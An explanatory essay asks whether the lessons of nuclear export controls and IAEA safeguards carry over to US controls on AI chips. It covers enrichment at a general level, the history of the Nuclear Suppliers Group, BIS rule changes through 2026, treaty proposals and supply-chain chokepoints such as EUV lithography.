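# Do the lessons of nuclear supply controls apply to AI chip export controls?

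## Nuclear and AI chip export controls in outline

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government's permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Since the 1970s, the main nuclear exporting states have coordinated such laws to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both are supply-side controls, which restrict access to the materials, equipment or knowledge needed for a capability but do little to reduce demand for it. The nuclear system has a fifty-year record of successes and failures. How far its lessons apply to chips depends on technical facts about how bombs and chips are made.

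### Why fissile material is the hard part of a bomb

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Very few materials can sustain such a reaction fast enough to explode. Weapon states have relied on highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, together called fissile material, and a bomb needs at least one of them. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon.

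Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that a bomb needs, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, puts the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent and for weapon-grade uranium at more than 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a reagent cannot separate them, and an enrichment plant has to use their difference in weight, which is about one per cent.

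The usual machine for this is the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins a uranium gas at very high speed so that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One pass enriches the gas only slightly. Wood and colleagues give a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the waste stream. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 more than a thousandfold, from about 1:140 to 9:1. Operators therefore connect centrifuges in series, in 30 to 40 stages even for an early design, and add more in parallel to produce a useful amount. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by how many it delivers in a year.

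Centrifuges are hard to control because the same machines can make both fuel for power stations and material for weapons. Wood and colleagues point out that a centrifuge plant just large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could produce highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Without rebuilding the plant, its operators could feed the low-enriched uranium back in at the start and begin making weapons material within days.

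Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors routinely produce it because some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can extract it from the spent fuel, a step called separation or reprocessing. But spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so this work must be done remotely and behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing also has a civil use in recycling fuel.

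### Safeguards and the suppliers' lists

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and encourages others to help them with it, and the states that already had weapons undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections under a system called safeguards. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists the methods as audits of nuclear material accounts, site visits, cameras, tamper-evident seals, and swabs that pick up traces of undeclared work. The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations.

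The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency sets itself deadlines for detecting the loss of a significant quantity: one month for plutonium already separated from spent fuel and for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for either material still inside irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need more work before it could be used in a weapon. Safeguards are meant to alert other governments in time to act, but they do not physically stop anyone from taking material.

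Safeguards cover what a state already has, while export controls limit what it can buy. Suppliers learned how to run export controls mostly from their failures. In 1971 a group of exporters formed the Zangger Committee and drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods whose sale would require safeguards. The list covered equipment but not technology, meaning designs and know-how. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, did not join.

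In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which such reactors use to slow neutrons down. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then Secretary of State, authorised secret talks among the leading suppliers. His officials regarded France as the crucial member, partly because they doubted that Japan and West Germany would join without it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, when seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, agreed guidelines that called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

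George Vest, the State Department official who had helped to found the NSG, judged that its guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing a weapons capability by itself. After the Gulf War, when Western governments discovered how much Iraq had built, the suppliers agreed on tougher controls. A trigger list of purely nuclear items had left out much of what a weapons programme buys, and the guidelines now have a second part for dual-use goods, which have both civil and nuclear uses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives machine tools and lasers as examples.

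### From chip design to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia, the American market leader, sells the best-known ones, including the H100 and its successors. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that most of these companies do not manufacture the chips they design, so producing a chip involves several companies.

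Design comes first. Engineers specify what the chip must do, use specialised software to turn that into a circuit layout, and test the layout by simulation. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate in *How AI Chips Are Made* that this takes a year or more for a leading chip. The designer then sends the resulting files to a fabrication plant, or fab. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips outside Huawei's separate chain.

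The fab works on discs of very pure silicon called wafers. Technicians coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, then print a pattern on it by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask. This printing is called lithography. Other machines then etch away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. Printing the finest features requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns.

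A finished processor is of little use unless data can reach it quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, provides this speed. It comes mostly from three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. In a last manufacturing stage, advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the H100 as having six memory stacks around its processor. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, rather than the printing of processors, were the main limits on how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025.

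Other companies mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks, and install them by the thousand in data centres. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips, by Epoch AI's count. Because a new chip does far more work than an old one, analysts often convert such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

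Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. In training, a developer starts with billions of adjustable numbers, uses the chips to make predictions about text or other data, measures the error, adjusts the numbers to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Running a trained model is called inference, and every answer requires new computation. The same chips can do both jobs, so a shortage limits how capable a model a company can train and how many people or automated agents the model can serve.

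### Four years of US chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the bureau's controls by what they apply to. Some cover listed items, some cover named buyers, and some restrict the services that Americans may provide. End-use controls cover even unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they will serve a forbidden purpose, so they are also called catch-all controls. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

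On 7 October 2022 BIS used these tools together. It barred the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone in China without a licence, restricted chip-making equipment, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there. The legal text shows the rules' origins in nuclear controls. US end-use controls had previously applied only to weapons of mass destruction, and BIS extended them to the making of advanced chips. It justified its limits on American personnel by arguing that their work could amount to support for such weapons.

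Under the first version of the rules, Nvidia went on selling China chips that fell slightly below the limits. BIS concluded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and widened the rules in October 2023 to cover them, but some had already reached China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, whose quality startled investors in early 2025, on Nvidia H800s that had been legal to sell until the revision. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and put 140 more companies on its list of restricted buyers.

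Until January 2025 the rules mainly targeted China and a limited group of other countries. That month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with countries sorted into tiers and controlled the weights (the trained numbers) of some AI models. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement without settling what that would be. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes later uncertainty about which parts of the rule still applied.

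Policy towards China itself then loosened. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The change covers chips below two limits, one on memory speed and the other a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An exporter must also show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it sells in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

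Trade under this arrangement did not last long. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. However, Beijing had been withholding its own approval for large imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, which is an unusual problem for an export control. Some 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

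The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It has also formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster see a long trend towards tighter control "in fits and starts", which seems fair if January 2026 is treated as an interruption in that trend.

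### What it takes for a nuclear lesson to transfer

A nuclear lesson applies to chips if the condition that made it hold in the nuclear case also exists for chips. Similarity between the two sets of rules is not enough. For example, IAEA safeguards and US chip rules both contain numerical thresholds, but the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium is useful because the amount a bomb needs depends largely on physics and changes little over decades. The lesson about thresholds applies to chips only if the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system is similarly stable.

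A lesson may also apply to one part of the chip supply chain, such as a 165-ton lithography machine with a single manufacturer, but not to another, such as a chip that fits in a suitcase. Where a lesson doesn't apply, chip controls might still work for other reasons, but the nuclear record would not be evidence that they will.

The nuclear record suggests seven candidates:

1. Control the step that is hardest to reproduce, which for a bomb is making fissile material.
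2. Expect delay, not permanent denial, because a determined state may in time build for itself what others refuse to sell it.
3. Fix thresholds to quantities that make a strategic difference, as the IAEA does with the significant quantity.
4. Control the end use as well as the listed item, since a weapons programme also buys ordinary industrial goods.
5. Watch intermediaries and transit points, the channels through which the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.
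6. Bring in all the suppliers, because one exporter outside the arrangement can sell what the rest have agreed to withhold.
7. Pair denial with incentives, such as the help with civil nuclear power that the NPT held out to states willing to forgo the bomb.

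## The case for treating chips like enriched uranium, and the case against

Calls to control AI the way states control nuclear technology became common in 2023, when OpenAI proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. The case for starting with chips was at first an argument by elimination. Building an advanced model takes data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). According to a CyberScoop article from that year, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the first two are essentially impossible to control, which leaves the hardware. Lennart Heim, who studied compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told CyberScoop that controlling hardware wasn't the best governance imaginable but was "the best one we have available".

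### Chips as uranium or as centrifuges

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares making chips to mining uranium ore and refining it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and training a model to enriching the uranium. Just as enrichment yields low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, training yields a model below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor it. Chips are also physical objects made by few companies, so sellers can withhold them and regulators can count them. The appendix therefore suggests using unique identifiers and inspections to track chips from the factory to the data centre, much as states keep accounts of nuclear material.

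According to a footnote in the same appendix, this mapping is inexact. A chip processes data, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The trained model then corresponds to the enriched uranium.

The nuclear system treats materials and machines differently. Inspectors can count fissile material in "significant quantities", but they cannot judge a centrifuge or an H100 that way, because its danger depends on how its owner runs it. The closest nuclear precedent for chip controls is therefore the licensing of enrichment equipment, which Khan's network evaded, rather than the guarding of uranium.

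Sastry and colleagues concede other limits. Chips don't emit radiation that inspectors and border guards can detect, as uranium and plutonium do. Enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the training. The nuclear regime also developed over decades in response to crises, and governments still argue over the resulting patchwork.

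They nevertheless find the comparison encouraging, because few states have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one. That record is weaker evidence for supply controls than it looks, because some governments never wanted a bomb. The appendix claims only that the control regimes "likely deserve some credit".

### Uranium rules for chips, and whom they would stop

The boldest version of the comparison comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a technology founder (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Its goal is to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and would verify the disposal of obsolete ones.

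Chips can also be controlled in a way that uranium cannot. A chip could determine its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel to several known points. Its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, could then shut it down if it were in a forbidden country.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken compute's effect on an AI system's capability to fissile material's effect on a weapon's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. That correlation supports the view that compute matters a great deal, but it doesn't establish an AI equivalent of the significant quantity.

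The uranium-style controls also differ from US policy in their target, which is mainly "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Between great powers, the proposal relies on deterrence, with each side prepared to sabotage a rival's AI project if it became too threatening. The US chip rules are aimed mainly at China, which has its own chip industry and far more money than any terrorist group. A good argument for keeping chips from terrorists therefore does not show that the United States can keep them from China.

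### Treaties on the nuclear model

Two of Sastry's co-authors used the comparison to design international agreements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for advanced AI, and members would refuse to supply large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not comply.

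The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Chip companies record each advanced chip and its transfers in a registry.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks or a requirement for continuing authorisation.
4. Members withhold chips from states outside the safeguards system.

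Belfield admits that the scheme would encourage smuggling, divide states into haves and have-nots as the NPT did, and risk further tension with China. But it would give an excluded state a way to regain access, which the 2024 US controls did not. Article III makes trade conditional on behaviour that inspectors can check, so a buyer has a reason to accept inspection.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more weight on what members would receive. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civil nuclear technology. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits with other members, and jointly keep dangerous systems from outsiders, partly through export controls. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.

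It is uncertain whether such offers would attract states as nuclear assistance did. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the philanthropic organisation Longview, told CyberScoop that most states value the IAEA for its practical help, but that he saw no clear market failure that would stop AI's benefits from spreading anyway. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips or model weights and then leave. He also grants that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost.

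The most restrictive proposal would bind the leading powers themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to work towards AI far more capable than humans. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing, and monitor runs above 10^22. They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members would also deny chips and chip-making inputs to countries outside the agreement.

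Better algorithms could produce more capable models within those limits, so the agreement would also restrict some AI research. This is a large addition to the nuclear model, and it is needed because the comparison is weak in one respect, which is that compute is only one of the things that make a model capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and had no military substitute for.

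The engineering isn't ready either. Several proposals depend on technical verification, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which treats the NPT and the IAEA as one of the clearest precedents for AI. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms that such proposals invoke in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use are available now, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation. Meters built into chips could do more, but they still need research. One estimate Ansari cites is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make the meters harder to enforce.

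### The objection from general-purpose technology

Horowitz and Kahn reject the framework altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Their first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial or otherwise unrelated to weapons. Nuclear fission, by contrast, has one overwhelmingly important geopolitical use, in weapons, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

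They also argue that AI has no input that governments can reliably withhold. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. Compute is the nearest equivalent, but people smuggle chips, China may learn to make better ones, and improved algorithms reduce the need for them. Export controls therefore give governments limited time, and the policy question is how to use it.

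Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. They allow that superintelligence might change this. They would rather look to bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Some of these objections to chip controls are stronger than others. AI's many uses make denial more harmful, since a refused chip might have gone to a hospital or a bank, but denial is still possible. The argument about inputs is more direct, but it overstates how well nuclear controls restricted fissile material, which determined states have learned to produce for themselves. Nuclear export controls also worked by causing delay, so it is useful to compare how long each kind of control delays a state.

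The value of chips grows gradually with their number, so chip controls can tolerate more leakage than nuclear ones. Nuclear controls have failed at their main task if one bomb's worth of plutonium gets through, but a buyer that gets a tenth of the chips it wanted still has much less computing power than it sought. Chip controls also achieve less when they work, because a country with fewer chips still has AI.

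### What an imperfect analogy can teach

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, offers a different reply to critics who list disanalogies. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language work that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain to give advice about AI, then followed up the references. The review covers 43 works in four problem areas:

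- **Early development of a transformative technology.** Several works examine the years around the first atomic bomb, including failed attempts at secrecy and international control.
- **International security and strategy.** This includes arms races, deterrence and proposals to control chips as a critical input.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress its limits.
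- **Domestic safety regulation.** Here the models are nuclear power licensing, liability law and the reporting of accidents.

Hatz found that authors often use the analogy in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how the two cases differ. It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. Authors also draw warnings from it, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such control. One of the reviewed works attributes that rejection to a perception that the plan would lock in American dominance. China could respond the same way to a chip agreement that froze the present American lead.

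Comparing AI with nuclear technology can be informative even if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, provided that the researcher can identify the difference responsible. This is a good reason to make the comparison, but it is not evidence that chip controls work. The 43 works are also a poor guide to how many experts find the analogy persuasive, because Hatz chose authors who draw lessons from the nuclear case and left out those who discuss the analogy without engaging closely with it.

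### Danger, institutions and control

Much of the public argument conflates three claims: that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that it needs similar international institutions, and that governments can control chips as they control fissile material. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. This comparison is about danger and gives no reason to think that refusing to sell would keep China from getting the chips elsewhere.

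Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about the same comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. Patel's case was that compute can train and run models that find unknown flaws in software, so that it "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang called the uranium analogy "lousy" and replied that a chip is something China can make for itself. Patel was talking mainly about danger and Huang about control, so both could have been right. (Both chief executives also have a commercial interest: Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.)

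Policymakers can also mistake ease of control for danger. An EUV machine harms nobody, but it is one of the easiest goods in the world to withhold because only one company makes it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute became central to AI policy partly because it suits existing export controls, which rely on thresholds and licensed shipments. Policymakers started from the reasonable observation that compute limits frontier research, then came to treat it as a measure of how easily AI could become a weapon.

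Export controls could fail even if advanced AI is as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. American controls will not keep China from building such systems if it can manufacture enough chips, or if better algorithms let developers manage with fewer. The danger might persuade governments to spend more on enforcement and suppliers to cooperate, but it would not make chips harder to manufacture or easier to find in a shipping container.

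Controlling chip supply also doesn't require an IAEA for AI. The United States has restricted chip sales since 2022 without a treaty or an international inspectorate. An international body can also exist without supply controls, as in civil aviation, where one sets standards but does not try to stop countries from acquiring aircraft. Whether the chip controls will hold is a separate question from how dangerous AI is or whether an international AI agency would be useful.

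## Where each supply chain is narrow

The first lesson of nuclear supply controls is to restrict the step that is hardest to reproduce. The number of producers doesn't reliably identify that step, since some steps have few producers only because the world needs few, and a determined newcomer could join them. An export control stays effective only where a newcomer would fail or need many years to succeed.

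### From uranium ore to a bomb

More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and Kazakhstan produces around two-fifths of the world's supply. A large power reactor needs roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, but a bomb needs only a few tonnes. Withholding ore therefore slows a weapons programme very little, because the programme can rely on a small mine with low-grade ore that would be uneconomic for generating electricity.

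The next step is conversion, which turns the mined concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The chemistry is decades old, and Iran and Pakistan both built their own plants. Commercial supply is narrow, with large plants only in Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States, because a handful of plants can serve every reactor in the world.

Enrichment is narrower, with four companies selling nearly all of the world's commercial supply: Russia's Rosatom, the British-German-Dutch firm Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano. More than a dozen states have run an enrichment plant of some size, and a similar number have separated plutonium from spent fuel. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Making the fissile material for a weapon is harder than designing the weapon, though design also takes skill.

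Suppliers concentrated on enrichment and reprocessing partly because these steps are difficult, and partly because their product can go straight into a weapon. Also, most countries with reactors do neither, because they can buy fuel. A supplier could refuse to sell an enrichment plant and still sell the reactor and its fuel, which limited the downside of refusing and honoured the NPT's promise of civil nuclear help.

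Wood and colleagues identified a weak point in that argument in Physics Today (2008). Even if a country's own enrichment cost three times the market price, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. A government can plausibly call that a small premium for a secure fuel supply, whatever its real purpose.

Enrichment was also much harder to reproduce before centrifuges spread. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Its separation factor is no more than 1.004, so reaching weapon grade takes more than 1,700 stages, against 30 to 40 with early centrifuges. A diffusion plant runs hundreds or thousands of large compressors and uses about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, which Wood and colleagues compare to a food-service business. Few states could afford a diffusion plant, and none could easily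 hide one. Centrifuges removed both obstacles, but the problem went largely unnoticed while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had the technology.

A chokepoint can therefore disappear when someone finds an easier way to do the same job.

### What a centrifuge is made from

Once Khan had copied Urenco's designs, suppliers could no longer rely on keeping the centrifuge secret, so controls on the materials and equipment needed to build it became more important. The NSG's dual-use list includes maraging steel (a very strong alloy), high-strength aluminium and carbon fibre, because a rotor can spin fast without breaking only if it is strong for its weight. The list also includes frequency converters, which regulate the electricity that drives the motors, and some of the machine tools that shape and balance rotors.

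All of these goods have civil uses. Aircraft manufacturers buy carbon fibre and strong alloys, and factories use frequency converters to run motors. Many companies in many countries make these goods, and a seller may have no reason to suspect an order. According to a history of centrifuge programmes in Nuclear Engineering International, Iran acquired high-strength aluminium, maraging steel, vacuum pumps, balancing machines and computer-controlled machine tools between 1985 and 1997, many of them from Germany and Switzerland. It also obtained about 2,000 finished components.

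Centrifuges are complex, though less so than the machines that make chips. Libya bought centrifuges, thousands of components and a precision machine shop, but told the IAEA that it had never produced a working machine. In 2004 inspectors found the equipment still in its boxes. Even so, a weapons programme doesn't need high-capacity centrifuges. Urenco's early models did one unit of separative work a year or less, and its later ones approached 100. Pakistan made the material for its first weapons with machines rated at up to about five units a year.

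### What an EUV machine does

The narrowest step in the chip chain is the printing of the finest patterns. Engineers estimate the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ covers the other improvements engineers can make to the process. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33. With the same k₁, they can print features about three and a half times finer than the best DUV machines can. A newer EUV model with an aperture of 0.55 can print features nearly six times finer than DUV.

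Chipmakers can partly compensate for DUV's longer wavelength through multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures, each carrying part of the pattern. This requires more masks and more process steps, and each extra step is another chance to spoil the chip. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* presents EUV's ability to print such layers in one exposure as a way for customers to cut costs and get more working chips from each wafer. DUV is therefore an inferior substitute for EUV, as an early centrifuge is for a modern one, but a state willing to pay for the waste can use either.

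EUV light is itself difficult to make. As ASML describes the process, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. The droplets are about 30 micrometres across, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, which makes them thinner than most human hairs.

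Gases absorb the light, so its whole path has to be a near-vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers of material and is polished to a smoothness of less than an atom's thickness. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, if one of them were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be a millimetre tall.

### Why only one company makes it

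ASML designs and assembles the machine, but depends on other companies for its most difficult parts. The German firm TRUMPF makes the laser, and Zeiss makes the optics in southern Germany. The finished machine weighs 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts, according to TRUMPF. Zeiss may be the narrowest point in the chip supply chain. ASML calls it the sole supplier of its lenses, mirrors and other critical optical components, and says that the number of machines it can build depends on how many optics Zeiss can make. If Zeiss stopped for a prolonged period, ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

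Someone who took an EUV machine apart would learn what the pieces were, but not how to make them or keep them working together for months. Engineers hold much of that knowledge, and ASML reports that people with the right expertise are scarce and that other industries don't usually produce them. Although ASML was already the world's leading lithography company, it took five years to go from introducing its present line of EUV machines in 2013 to shipping the first one for high-volume production in 2018. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025.

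ASML's rivals provide better evidence of how hard EUV machines are to build. Canon and Nikon have made lithography machines for decades, and ASML says both have substantial money and broad patent portfolios. They still compete with ASML only in DUV, even though they face no export ban on European components. A Chinese manufacturer has to build an EUV machine with less outside help. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China has an EUV prototype, but that it has yet to make a chip.

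### Fabrication, memory, packaging and design

TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which uses the same research firm's figures, puts Samsung at 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC at 5.4 per cent. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips, where it has almost no competition outside China. They may also make SMIC look technically closer to Samsung than it is, because they count revenue from old and new processes equally.

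TSMC is hard to replace for a different reason from ASML. It has learned through practice to run hundreds of steps in sequence and still produce a high proportion of working chips. Its suppliers also sell machines to its competitors. Achieving this at the leading edge requires EUV machines, but Samsung has those too and remains far behind TSMC in sales.

High-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, accounts for a growing share of the cost of building an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory rose from about half of AI chip component costs at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, twice as much as the H200.

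CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging, places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that connects them with short, very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, so advanced packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity and memory became the tighter constraint.

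Such shortages are weaker evidence about export controls than they seem. A bottleneck is a step that produces less than customers want, whereas a chokepoint is a step for which an excluded customer has no other supplier. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor wafers. Advanced wafers were therefore the loosest of these constraints for American companies, which could outbid phone makers for them, but among the tightest for Chinese companies without access to TSMC.

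Shortages, however, make controls easier to enforce, because a seller with a waiting list has less reason to lobby against a ban or look for ways around it. When the United States restricted HBM sales to China, the four American designers were increasing their orders so quickly that they took nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025. The memory companies lost a large market and still sold out. ASML may soon be in a similar position. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the company expects its planned output to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

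Design is the least narrow step. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips that the largest designers had sold by the end of 2025, and for over 66 per cent of the computing power in use. But others are growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Nvidia alone refused to sell to a customer, the customer could buy from another designer. But Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American, so the US government can control them all. Huawei, which is Chinese, designs competitive chips but has trouble getting them made.

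### Chips, machines and the parts of machines

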